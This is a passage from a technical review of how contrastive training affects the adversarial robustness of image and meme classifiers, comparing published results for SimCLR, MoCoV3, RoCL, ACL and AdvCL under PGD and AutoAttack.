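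The text alterations are less directly related to the attacks. During training, the program edits the text itself, producing spellings such as "everyon3" or "c|aims". The attacks instead damage the picture, and any spelling errors arise when the OCR software misreads it. The typos and lookalike characters in training therefore stand in for OCR errors.

Lookalike characters may be a fair substitute for real OCR errors, because OCR software also confuses characters with similar shapes. But the software can also miss whole words, and none of the training alterations removes a word. Xu and colleagues had taken a more direct approach for handwritten Chinese by training on simulated OCR errors, and their classifier improved on real ones. The meme study doesn't test the defence against someone who types a misspelt slur into a meme in clear letters, a common way to evade a filter.

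It also lacks a classifier trained on the same altered memes with cross-entropy alone. The cross-entropy term appears to use only the original memes, so the altered copies affected the classifier only through the contrastive loss. Plain augmentation might have helped where the contrastive loss did harm, since it helped more than a contrastive loss in Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas's experiments with misspelt questions. The alterations may also have been unsuitable for memes whatever the loss. This combination of alterations and loss failed on average, but the results don't show which part was responsible.

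### Why MAMI fared worst

Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the poor results on MAMI to its image quality. They say its images have very low resolution and cite an average bit depth of 4.30, compared with 9.54 for FBHM and 43.90 for HarMeme. If they are right, the classifier learns little from further degraded copies of images that are already poor.

Bit depth is an odd measure here. It normally means the number of bits that store each pixel's colour, not the resolution. An ordinary colour photograph has 24, so it is unclear what an average of 43.90 represents. The undefended classifiers also scored about 85 on MAMI, their best result on any dataset, despite its poor pictures. Lowering the quality of the HarMeme pictures and training again could test the explanation, but Aggarwal and colleagues do not report doing this.

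Another possible cause is false negatives, which are pairs with the same label that the loss pushes apart. Given the share of hateful memes in each dataset, two memes drawn at random have the same label about 50% of the time on MAMI, 53% on FBHM and 61% on HarMeme. False negatives may well have weakened the defence on all three, but they alone can't explain why it did worst on MAMI, where they are least common.

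### Later tests on larger models

At least one later study, *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), reused an attack from this experiment. The researchers applied heavy salt-and-pepper noise to hateful memes and gave them to InternVL3-14B, a large multimodal model. They also tested their own method, PatMD, which uses no contrastive training. PatMD searches a collection of earlier memes for ones that might mislead the model in a similar way and adds short warnings about those mistakes to the prompt.

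| Model | Macro-F1, original memes | Macro-F1, heavy noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 68.24 | 67.70 | 0.54 |
| InternVL3-14B with PatMD | 75.06 | 73.34 | 1.72 |

Both versions of the newer model lost less than UNITER, which had lost 2.04 points to this type of attack on FBHM. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different test sets and may have used different amounts of noise. Wang and colleagues also treat a meme's text as a separate input. If they supplied clean text with the noisy pictures, the attack affected only the pictures, whereas in the earlier study it could also corrupt the text by causing OCR errors.

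PatMD's score fell more than the plain model's when noise was added, but it was still 5.64 points higher under attack. Wang and colleagues suggest that PatMD depends more on fine visual detail, which noise destroys. Readers need both the drops and the attacked scores, because the drops alone would rank the plain model first and the attacked scores alone would not show that PatMD is more sensitive to noise. Aggarwal and colleagues give no score on unaltered memes for the contrastively trained UNITER, so readers can work out its attacked scores but not its drops.

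Distorted pictures are also a fairly mild test. *Meme Trojan* (2024) argues that degrading image quality does not adequately address the security of meme classifiers. It instead studies backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that a hidden trigger later makes the classifier give the wrong answer. Random alterations during training are not designed to prevent this. The simple distortions still matter because they lowered scores on HarMeme almost to the level of guessing, and anyone with an image editor can apply them.

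Other researchers have tested meme classifiers on unseen subject matter rather than unseen distortions. Wang and colleagues collected 500 political memes posted on the social network X between April and July 2025. PatMD classified 72.6% of them correctly and the plain model 67.0%, even though the collection of earlier memes contained none of them.

Contrastive training has done better on this kind of test. In their second training stage, Mei and colleagues compare each meme with two similar ones, one with the same label and one with the opposite label. The loss pulls the same-label meme closer and pushes the opposite-label meme away, so there are no false negatives (memes pushed away despite having the same label).

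They then tested the model on a dataset it had not been trained on. For each test meme, the model found the most similar labelled examples in the new dataset and chose its answer by a vote among their labels. The table shows how the contrastive stage affected accuracy.

| Training and test data | Without contrastive stage | With contrastive stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes only | 81.4% | 82.1% |
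| HarMeme only | 86.2% | 88.1% |
| Trained on HarMeme, tested on Hateful Memes | 66.7% | 69.3% |
| Trained on Hateful Memes, tested on HarMeme | 78.7% | 81.7% |

The contrastive stage helped more when the subject matter was new, but the gain depended on having labelled examples of the new memes. When the same model used its ordinary classification layer instead of the vote, it was right only 55.4% of the time on Hateful Memes and 52.2% on HarMeme. Its representations were still useful for finding similar memes, but the boundary it had learned between hateful and harmless memes did not fit the new ones.

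In a later version of the work, *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025), Mei and colleagues also report that their method withstands adversarial attacks better than ordinary fine-tuning. This result is more encouraging for contrastive training on memes, but their method compares different memes by their labels, so the result is not evidence that pairing a meme with a blurred or misspelt copy protects against new attacks.

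Some changes to a meme should change the classifier's answer. *SAFE-MEME* (Nandi, Sharma and Chakraborty, 2024) presents a test set of 1,238 memes in which the same picture appears with explicitly hateful, implicitly hateful and harmless text. In one example, three open models misclassified the harmless version, while GPT-4o classified all three versions correctly. *Labels or Input?* (2025) adds 2,479 neutral counterparts of existing memes to the Hateful Memes dataset to test whether classifiers rely on misleading associations between pictures and text.

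A classifier could score well on distorted memes and still fail these tests if it relies too much on pictures that often appear in hateful memes and too little on the words. Blur, noise and typos leave the label unchanged, so training on positive pairs made from them can make a classifier less sensitive to such distortions. This doesn't directly train it to detect the few changed words that turn a harmless meme into a hateful one.

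## Random augmentations against optimised attacks

Contrastive training on random views does little against an attacker who searches for the most damaging change. When the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the usual limit, such attacks defeat contrastive image classifiers almost every time, as they do ordinary ones. At much smaller limits, the training method makes some difference, but researchers disagree about which methods do better and why.

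### Random and worst-case directions

A linear classifier shows why random training need not help. Its score is a weighted sum w·x + b, so a perturbation r shifts the score by

w·r = ‖w‖ × ‖r‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and r. An attacker lines r up with w, which makes the cosine 1 and the shift as large as possible. For a random direction, the squared cosine averages 1/d, where d is the number of input values. (The squared cosines with d perpendicular axes always add up to 1, and no axis is favoured.) A random perturbation therefore typically shifts the score about √d times less than the worst one of the same length. For a 32-by-32 colour image (d = 3,072), the factor is about 55, the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' model, which limits the change to each pixel value instead of the total length.

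*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved this √d gap for linear classifiers. In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extended it to neural networks whose decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes, is nearly flat around the input. They also showed that an attacker who can only combine m random directions needs a change √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker needs. With m at 1% of d, about 31 directions for a small colour image, the factor is only 10, so even a very restricted search does far more damage than random noise. In their tests on four image networks, the average length of the restricted attacker's smallest successful change was within 10% of the prediction.

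The gap also means that a low error rate on random noise gives little assurance. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a linear example in which noise with standard deviation 0.1 on each value causes errors 1% of the time. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the original in ℓ2 distance, but the nearest error is only 0.23 away. That distance is 0.1 times 2.33, the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds 1% of the time. By the same formula, doubling it would require an error rate of about two in a million.

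Real networks are far from that. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images correctly classified only 77.5% of test images with the same kind of noise. Training on noise improved resistance to optimised attacks only moderately, and less than adversarial training did.

SimCLR's augmentations differ from these small random steps. Colour distortion, for instance, makes large changes, but it has only a few settings and changes all the pixels together. An attacker can set 3,072 values separately, and most of the resulting patterns look nothing like a crop or a colour shift, so the contrastive loss barely constrains the encoder on them.

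### SimCLR under attack

Kim and colleagues tested SimCLR as a baseline for their own method, which trains on adversarial views. They pretrained networks on CIFAR-10, froze them, and trained a linear classifier on unaltered images. They then attacked the resulting classifier with 20-step PGD. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network and training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 0.25 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ1 7.84 | ℓ1 12 |
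|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, cross-entropy | 92.82 | 0.00 | 20.77 | 12.96 | 28.47 | 15.56 |
| ResNet-18, supervised contrastive | 94.05 | 0.08 | 22.17 | 10.29 | 38.87 | 22.58 |
| ResNet-18, SimCLR | 91.25 | 0.63 | 15.30 | 2.08 | 41.49 | 25.76 |
| ResNet-50, cross-entropy | 93.12 | 0.00 | 13.42 | 3.44 | 28.78 | 13.98 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 92.69 | 0.07 | 25.13 | 3.85 | 50.17 | 31.63 |

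Under ℓ∞ attacks, the smaller SimCLR network classified 63 of 10,000 test images (0.63%) correctly, while the ordinary network classified none correctly. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 44.5% correctly. Under ℓ2 attacks, SimCLR did worse than ordinary training on the smaller network and better on the larger one.

SimCLR's lead under ℓ1 attacks looks more promising because it appears on both networks and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, but the attack may have missed many errors. An ℓ1 budget of 12 permits every change of up to 0.22 in ℓ2, and many larger ones. A thorough ℓ1 attack should therefore have brought the smaller SimCLR network close to the 15.3% it scored under the ℓ2 attack at 0.25, but the network still scored 25.8%. Gupta and colleagues also found the opposite ranking at almost the same ℓ1 budget.

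### Gupta and colleagues' controlled comparison

Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks in three ways, each for 1,000 passes through the data. All three used the same augmentations, except that cross-entropy training used weaker colour jitter. They averaged the results over five runs. Their AutoAttack budget was 1/255, an eighth of the usual one.

| Dataset and training | Unaltered | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 1/255 | PGD, ℓ2 0.25 | PGD, ℓ1 8 |
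|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 18.6% | 15.7% | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-10, supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| CIFAR-10, self-supervised contrastive | 92.7% | 13.7% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 74.9% | 13.6% | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-100, supervised contrastive | 76.3% | 11.9% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, self-supervised contrastive | 68.9% | 8.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

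Self-supervised contrastive training came last in every column. Supervised contrastive training came first in every CIFAR-10 column. On CIFAR-100, it came first on unaltered images and under the ℓ1 attack, but cross-entropy did better under the other two attacks.

The order of the methods is more reliable than the exact figures. Elsewhere in the paper, the self-supervised CIFAR-10 accuracy is 17.1%, not 8.3%, under the ℓ2 attack at 0.25, and 21.1% under an ℓ1 attack with a budget of 12. A larger ℓ1 budget can't raise a network's accuracy, so the attack settings or the networks must have differed. At 8/255, PGD and AutoAttack each reduced the accuracy of both the supervised and self-supervised networks to 0.0%.

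Video classifiers showed a similar gap. On UCF101, a set of clips of human actions, a supervised network classified 59.4% of unaltered clips correctly, and a contrastive one called CVRL classified 60.2%. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, their accuracy fell to 12.6% and 3.7%.

### The false-negative explanation

Gupta and colleagues attribute the weakness to false negatives, which spread each class out over the sphere of representations. The images of a class then lie closer to those of other classes, so an attacker doesn't have to move them as far to cross a boundary. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the average distance within a class after supervised contrastive training, but only 1.19 times after self-supervised training. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) repeats this explanation and names the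 supervised contrastive loss as one remedy.

Gupta and colleagues' remedy, which needs no labels, stops treating an image as a negative once its similarity to the anchor exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.7 as the representations improve. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing a little over half the gap with the supervised contrastive network. An earlier method by Huynh and colleagues, which also cancels suspected false negatives, was more accurate on unaltered images (94.9% against 93.5%) but reached only 14.7% under attack.

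The remedy is the best evidence for the explanation because it directly changes how negatives are treated. However, some images that closely resemble the anchor belong to other classes, so the remedy also removes the most difficult true negatives, and part of the gain may come from that.

The results on CIFAR-100 support the explanation less. About 10% of negatives are false with ten equal classes and 1% with a hundred, so false negatives should do less harm on CIFAR-100. But self-supervised training trailed cross-entropy by 4.9 points under AutoAttack on both datasets. The supervised contrastive loss, which has no false negatives, also fell behind cross-entropy on CIFAR-100.

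False negatives can also have little effect on ordinary accuracy when there are many classes. In *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026), with 5,994 speakers as classes, only about 0.017% of negative pairs were false, and removing them lowered the error rate by a relative 6.7%. The experiment did not involve attacks.

### Seven self-supervised methods on ImageNet

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, judged self-supervised training more favourably. They compared published ResNet-50 networks, trained on ImageNet by seven self-supervised methods, with a supervised one. Their attack settings include 18 that compute a separate perturbation for each image and 16 universal attacks, which add one fixed pattern to every image.

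Only SimCLR and MoCoV3 use a contrastive loss with negatives. MoCoV3 compares each view with the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder and adds a small network that predicts this output. BYOL makes a similar prediction but has no negatives. The other four also don't push pairs apart, and use other methods to avoid giving every image the same vector. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

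| Training method | Unaltered | Per-image attacks | Universal attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.6 | 34.0 | 47.8 | 40.5 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 32.9 | 45.8 | 38.9 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 33.1 | 41.3 | 37.0 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 33.1 | 40.2 | 36.5 |
| Supervised | 76.1 | 31.4 | 38.0 | 34.5 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 27.3 | 41.9 | 34.2 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 27.9 | 37.8 | 32.6 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 26.6 | 38.3 | 32.1 |

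Only four of the seven methods beat supervised training overall, so Çağatan and colleagues overstate the result when they write that self-supervised models are consistently more robust. They often measure robustness by the share of accuracy lost. On that measure, SimCLR does slightly better than the supervised network (a 53% loss against 55%) because it started with lower accuracy.

Much of the advantage comes from the universal attacks. MoCoV3 led the supervised network by 9.8 points on universal attacks and by 2.7 on per-image attacks, while DINO led it on universal attacks but trailed it on per-image ones. A universal pattern is a realistic threat because an attacker can compute it once and reuse it, but it is usually weaker than a perturbation made for one image.

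The averages also combine attacks of very different strength. Changing a single pixel left every network above 66% accuracy, while the C&W attack left none above 0.2%. Robust accuracy is the share of images still classified correctly under every attack, so an average of 40.5% overstates it. When Çağatan and colleagues ran PGD for 40 steps at 1/255, no network's accuracy exceeded 1.2%.

### How far the two studies conflict

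Çağatan and colleagues say their findings contradict those of Gupta and colleagues. However, Gupta and colleagues had also tested published ImageNet networks, and both studies used several of the same attacks with the same budgets. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of ResNet-50 networks trained with the four methods that appear in both studies. PGD ran for 40 steps.

| Training method | FGSM 1/255, Gupta | FGSM 1/255, Çağatan | PGD 0.25/255, Gupta | PGD 0.25/255, Çağatan |
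|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 13.50 | 13.47 | 32.61 | 39.82 |
| Supervised | 11.53 | 12.18 | 28.22 | 35.39 |
| SimCLR | 8.85 | 8.84 | 10.89 | 26.79 |
| SwAV | 5.95 | 6.35 | 11.73 | 26.73 |

The FGSM results are almost identical. The PGD results differ, perhaps because of different step sizes, but in both studies BYOL is the most robust, followed by supervised training, with SimCLR and SwAV well behind. On the attacks the studies share, both find SimCLR less robust than supervised training. The more favourable overall conclusion comes from including other methods and other attacks.

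The main addition is MoCoV3, whose ResNet-50 version scored 42.6% under the PGD attack at 0.25/255, seven points above the supervised network. Gupta and colleagues had tested MoCoV3 only as a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. That version scored 39.9% under the same attack, against 59.6% for a supervised transformer. The results don't contradict each other, because Çağatan and colleagues did not test a supervised transformer. The effect of contrastive training seems to depend heavily on the network.

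The main conflict is over the explanation. MoCoV3 was the most robust network on average, even though it uses negatives and about one in a thousand of them is false on ImageNet, the same share as for SimCLR. DINO has no negatives, but its ResNet-50 version scored only 25.9% under the same PGD attack, about the same as SimCLR. Earlier versions of MoCo used the same kind of loss as MoCoV3 and scored 18.0% and 24.1%. The versions differ in their projection and prediction heads, batch size and augmentations, which evidently affect robustness a great deal.

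Çağatan and colleagues also measured distances within and between classes for all eight networks on CIFAR-10. They found no meaningful correlation between these distances and robustness, which counts against the second half of Gupta and colleagues' argument.

Gupta and colleagues' CIFAR experiments isolate the effect of the loss better, however, because they used one network design and nearly the same augmentations throughout, whereas the published ImageNet networks differ in many ways. False negatives may well do harm on CIFAR-10, where they make up a tenth of all negatives, but explain little on ImageNet. Neither study tested a two-class problem, where false negatives are far more common.

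The differences between these networks on ImageNet matter little in practice. They are clearest at a perturbation of 0.25/255, a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, so saving the attacked image in such a file would round the change away. At 1/255, which the file can record, PGD defeats all of these ResNet-50 networks almost completely.

### Removing augmentations from BYOL

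Çağatan and colleagues also compared BYOL networks trained with different augmentations. BYOL uses no negative examples, so the comparison concerns the augmentations and not the contrastive loss. The last two columns show the average percentage of its original accuracy that each network lost.

| Augmentations | Accuracy, unaltered | Lost to per-image attacks | Lost to universal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
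| All | 74.6% | 56% | 39% |
| Crop and colour only | 69.2% | 60% | 48% |
| All except colour distortion | 63.8% | 64% | 46% |

Çağatan and colleagues conclude that augmentations mattered little for per-image attacks and somewhat more for universal ones. They report that the network trained without colour distortion lost 60% of its accuracy under per-image attacks, but their accuracies of 63.77% before the attack and 22.98% under it give the 64% shown here. With that correction, leaving out colour distortion increased the loss about as much under per-image attacks (8 points) as under universal ones (7 points). Only the network trained on crops and colour alone clearly fits their conclusion.

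A richer set of random augmentations seems to help a little against weak optimised attacks. Under 40 steps of PGD at 0.25/255, accuracy was 39.8% with the full set and 25.8% without colour distortion. At 1/255 the benefit disappeared, and all three networks scored between 0.5% and 0.7%.

### After fine-tuning

These ImageNet results come from frozen encoders, but developers often fine-tune an encoder for their own task. Çağatan and colleagues transferred the eight networks to other image datasets and checked whether those that had lost the most accuracy on ImageNet also lost the most there. For per-image attacks, the rank correlation was 0.79 with a frozen encoder and only 0.12 after fine-tuning. For universal attacks, it was 0.83 with a frozen encoder and 0.88 after fine-tuning.

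Fine-tuning also reduced the average loss to per-image attacks from 60% to 49%, whereas Wu and Yeung had found that it made their contrastively trained text encoder less robust. On CIFAR-10, under FGSM at 0.25/255, SimCLR scored lower than the supervised network when the encoders were frozen (37.9% against 42.8%) but higher after fine-tuning (67.3% against 62.3%). FGSM is a single-step attack and this budget is tiny, so the scores are weak evidence about stronger attacks. Even so, a developer who plans to fine-tune can't choose an encoder by its resistance to per-image attacks on ImageNet, and has to test the fine-tuned classifier against attacks.

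## Contrastive training with adversarial views

Random augmentations rarely produce the changes an attacker would choose, so several defences add those changes during training. These defences search for the small perturbation that most increases the contrastive loss, add it to a view, and train the encoder to represent the perturbed view like the other views of the same image. This is adversarial training with the contrastive loss in place of cross-entropy, so neither the search nor the training needs class labels.

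### The search for a damaging view

Kim and colleagues call their method RoCL, short for robust contrastive learning. One training step runs as follows:

1. The program makes two random views of each image, t(x) and t′(x), using SimCLR's crops, flips, colour jitter and greyscale.
2. It attacks t(x) with seven steps of PGD on the contrastive loss. Each step moves every pixel value by 0.007, within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.
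3. It adds the attacked view, t(x)adv, to the positives for t(x).
4. It updates the encoder and the projection head to lower the loss.

The attack can raise the loss by moving a view away from its partner or towards views of other images. Suppose a batch contains two views each of photographs A and B. View A1 has a similarity of 0.9 to A2, 0.1 to B1 and 0.2 to B2. At a temperature of 0.5, the value RoCL uses, the loss for A1 is 0.37. If a perturbation changes the similarities to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the loss rises to 1.62, and the altered A1 is closer to both views of B than to A2.

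The search therefore targets the identity of the image, not its class. Confusing A with B does no harm to a classifier if both show cats. But with ten classes of equal size, about nine in ten of the other images belong to a different class, so resisting this attack should also help protect the predicted class, though only indirectly.

The choice of loss for the search has a large effect on robustness. Kim and colleagues tried four losses and attacked each resulting classifier with PGD at 8/255. Accuracy was 40.3% when the search used the contrastive loss, 40.1% with the squared distance between vectors, 21.1% with the sum of absolute differences, and 9.3% with cosine similarity alone.

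### RoCL's training objective

With t(x) as the anchor, write e(v) for exp(sim/τ), where sim is the similarity between t(x) and another view v. RoCL's main loss puts both positives inside one logarithm:

L = −log [ (e(t′) + e(adv)) / (e(t′) + e(adv) + Σₙ e(n)) ]

Here t′ is the second random view, adv is the attacked view, and n runs over the views of other images. A second term, weighted by λ = 1/256, is the ordinary contrastive loss with the attacked view as the anchor and t′(x) as its positive.

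Because the loss uses a single logarithm, its pull on each positive is proportional to that positive's e(v), so a positive already close to the anchor is pulled more strongly than one far away. If A2 has a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor and the attacked view has 0.3, the main loss pulls on A2 about 3.3 times as strongly, although the attacked view is the one that has moved. Taking a separate logarithm for each positive, as Khosla and colleagues do, would concentrate the pull on the attacked view. RoCL's second term also acts on the attacked view, but its weight, λ, is very small. Raising λ did not help. In shorter training runs with λ between 1/512 and 1/16, accuracy under PGD stayed between 35% and 38% and was lowest at 1/16.

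After 1,000 passes through the data, the developer freezes the encoder and trains a linear layer on unaltered, labelled images. Kim and colleagues also trained this layer on PGD examples, a method they call robust linear evaluation.

### Norms absent from the training

The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All the adversarial training used ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks are unseen in that they use a different norm, but they still use the PGD algorithm. TRADES is a supervised method that penalises differences between a network's outputs for an image and for its attacked copy.

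| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 0.25 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ1 7.84 | ℓ1 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 81.63 | 44.50 | 72.26 | 59.26 | 66.74 | 55.74 |
| TRADES | 77.03 | 48.01 | 68.07 | 57.93 | 62.93 | 53.79 |
| TRADES with SimCLR's augmentations | 73.26 | 42.71 | 65.25 | 56.13 | 62.89 | 55.95 |
| RoCL | 83.71 | 40.27 | 66.39 | 63.82 | 79.21 | 76.17 |
| RoCL, robust linear evaluation | 80.43 | 47.69 | 68.30 | 66.19 | 77.31 | 75.05 |

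Ordinary SimCLR had scored 0.63% under the ℓ∞ attack, so the adversarial views greatly improved robustness there. RoCL still trailed supervised adversarial training by about four points under that attack and by about six under the weaker ℓ2 attack. It led under the other three attacks, including by 4.6 points at ℓ2 0.5 and 20.4 points at ℓ1 12. A ResNet-50 and networks trained on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. Kim and colleagues conclude that keeping an image's identity stable under many perturbations is "a more fundamental solution" than supervised adversarial training.

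The augmentations don't explain the lead under ℓ1 attacks, since adding them to TRADES changed its accuracy under those attacks by at most about two points. But the table also shows reasons to doubt the lead. Doubling the ℓ2 budget from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered the supervised network's accuracy by 13 points and RoCL's by only 2.6, which may mean that the stronger attack had stalled. The ℓ1 attack also looks too weak, as it did against SimCLR. At a budget of 12 it lowered RoCL's accuracy by only 7.5 points, while the ℓ2 attack at 0.25 lowered it by 17.

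### The same method under stronger attacks

Luo and colleagues later measured RoCL's accuracy at 26.12% under AutoAttack, compared with the 40.27% Kim and colleagues had reported under PGD with the same ℓ∞ budget. The two figures come from different training runs. The network in the later test classified 77.90% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 83.71% in the original, so the stronger attack doesn't account for the whole difference.

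In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the RoCL network scored 79.90% on unaltered images, 39.54% under PGD and 28.38% under AutoAttack. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by 11 points, but lowered the supervised network's by only two, from 44.40% to 42.22%. A gap as large as RoCL's is a common sign of gradient masking.

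This leaves little confidence in RoCL's 4.6-point lead under PGD at ℓ2 0.5. RoCL would fall behind if a stronger ℓ2 attack also lowered its accuracy by nine points more than the supervised network's.

The ℓ1 results were much worse. Croce and Hein built an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack in *Mind the box* (2021). The most damaging ℓ1 attacks change relatively few pixel values by a lot, but the best number of values to change depends on the image. Earlier versions of PGD fixed that number in advance, while their version adjusts it during the search and accounts for the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

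Croce and Hein could not obtain the original RoCL models, so they retrained one with the published code. They compared its accuracy with a reported 81.18% at an ℓ1 budget of 12, a figure that matches a version of RoCL Kim and colleagues had fine-tuned with labels. The retrained network scored 15.1% under the new attacks. It was not an exact copy, since it classified 81.9% of unaltered images correctly and the original 91.3%, but that difference can't explain a drop of 66 points. Even SLIDE, an older ℓ1 attack, reduced its accuracy to 19.9%.

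A small part of the advantage may be real. Three other networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks scored between 4.9% and 8.3% in the same test. A fourth scored 16.9%, but Croce and Hein say its apparent robustness was already known to come from masked gradients. The networks differ in design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contrastive loss.

Networks that had trained on ℓ1 attacks, alone or with other norms, kept between 46.5% and 60.3%. Adding a norm afterwards takes little training. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021), three passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 made networks trained for one norm almost as robust to another as models specialised for it. A defender who expects ℓ1 attacks therefore does far better to train on them than to rely on robustness carrying over from ℓ∞.

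### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked images

Jiang, Chen and colleagues developed a similar method, ACL, at about the same time in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020). Their main addition concerns batch normalisation, a layer that shifts and rescales each internal feature using its average and spread over the batch. At test time the layer uses averages stored during training. Attacked images produce different feature statistics from clean ones, so a single set of averages fits neither well.

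ACL keeps separate normalisation values for clean and attacked images and shares all the other encoder weights between them. For each image, it makes two random views and an attacked copy of each. It then adds the contrastive loss for the clean pair to the contrastive loss for the attacked pair.

Jiang and colleagues compared this arrangement with simpler ones by using each as a starting point for supervised adversarial training with TRADES. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent.

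| Pre-training | Unaltered | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.90 | 49.36 |
| SimCLR, no attacked views | 81.57 | 49.97 |
| Both views attacked | 78.68 | 50.12 |
| One view attacked | 80.82 | 52.11 |
| Clean pair and attacked pair (ACL) | 82.19 | 52.82 |

Attacking both views without a clean pair lowered accuracy on unaltered images below that of a network with no pre-training. Using one shared set of normalisation values had an even larger effect. The last method then scored 73.15% on unaltered images and 40.10% under PGD, far worse than a network with no pre-training.

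Changing only these few values and retraining the linear layer can remove almost all of a classifier's protection. Jiang and colleagues tested this by keeping the encoder's other weights fixed. With the normalisation for attacked images and a linear layer trained on clean images, the classifier scored 79.76% on unaltered images and 30.31% under PGD. When they switched to the normalisation for clean images and trained a new linear layer, the scores were 91.02% and 0.20%.

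ACL was also tested on a broader range of unseen attacks than RoCL. Jiang and colleagues used 19 attacks from the collection by Kang and colleagues, which includes changes that no norm budget describes well. They compared ACL with Selfie, an earlier pre-training method in which a network learns to choose the right patch for a gap in an image, then gave both networks the same adversarial fine-tuning. ACL was 2.42 points more accurate on average and did worse on only one type, Gaussian noise, by 0.23 points.

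Its lead under the ℓ∞ attack used in training was 2.99 points, so most of the gain carried over. This is better evidence of a general benefit than RoCL's ℓ1 results, because it covers many kinds of change and the gain is plausible in size. However, the comparison is between two forms of pre-training, so it does not measure how much ACL adds to adversarial training alone on those 19 attacks.

### Attacking the unaltered image

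RoCL and ACL attack views that are already cropped and recoloured, whereas a real attacker usually starts from the whole photograph. AdvCL, by Fan and colleagues, instead adds the perturbation to the original image and uses the result as a third view alongside two ordinary random views. It chooses the perturbation that maximises the contrastive loss over all the views together. It also takes a separate logarithm for each positive pair, which avoids RoCL's weak pull on distant positives.

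AdvCL also uses a fourth view that contains only the image's fine detail, such as edges and texture, because attackers tend to alter that part. It also makes the encoder's training closer to classification. A previously trained network sorts the images into clusters, and the encoder learns to predict each image's cluster, in place of a class label, when the image is under attack.

Most of the gain in accuracy under PGD came from perturbing the unaltered image instead of a random view. With the cluster task in place, accuracy was 42.1% with one random view attacked, 42.5% with both attacked, and 43.5% with both attacked and two clean views added. It rose to 50.2% when the perturbation was applied to the unaltered image. Adding the view of fine detail raised it by 0.3 points. Removing the cluster task from the full method lowered accuracy from 50.5% to 48.9%.

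Under AutoAttack, AdvCL scored 42.57%, about the same as the 42.22% of the supervised network in that study. However, its clusters came from a network trained on ImageNet, so it had used far more images than competing methods. When Luo and colleagues replaced that network with one trained only on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 37.46% under AutoAttack and from 80.85% to 73.23% on unaltered images. Fan and colleagues had made a similar replacement and still measured 80.34% on unaltered images. These results conflict, so it is unclear how much the extra data contributed.

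### Why strong augmentation harms robustness

Contrastive training needs strong augmentation because it groups images by class when their altered views happen to look alike. Luo and colleagues found that the same augmentations make adversarial training less effective, and measured two causes on CIFAR-10.

One problem is a gap between training and test images. Supervised adversarial training usually applies only small shifts and horizontal flips. Luo and colleagues measured the statistical distance between the augmented training set and the unaltered test set, and found it was about six times as large with contrastive augmentations as with these mild ones. The training protects a small region around each augmented image, so protection around a recoloured close-up of a cat's ear may not extend to the photograph of the whole cat.

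The second cause is that classes begin to overlap. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can make two images identical if their pixel values differ by no more than 16/255. If the images belong to different classes, no classifier can then label both correctly under attack. With mild augmentation, all pairs of training images from different classes were more than 16/255 apart, but with contrastive augmentation the smallest distance was close to zero, partly because crops of plain black or white areas look identical. Training on such pairs pushes the classifier towards contradictory answers and distorts the boundary between classes.

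RoCL's control experiment fits this explanation. When Kim and colleagues trained TRADES with SimCLR's augmentations, its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack fell from 48.01% to 42.71%, and its accuracy on unaltered images also fell. They ran the control to show that RoCL's robustness did not come from augmentation. The result also suggests that RoCL was robust despite its augmentations, and that attacking the unaltered image helped AdvCL so much because it avoided part of the problem.

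### From strong to weak augmentation

Luo and colleagues control the strength of every augmentation except the horizontal flip with a single setting, s, which runs from 0 to 1. The flip probability stays at 50%.

| Strength s | Smallest share of the image in a crop | Views with colour jitter | Largest change in brightness | Views in greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
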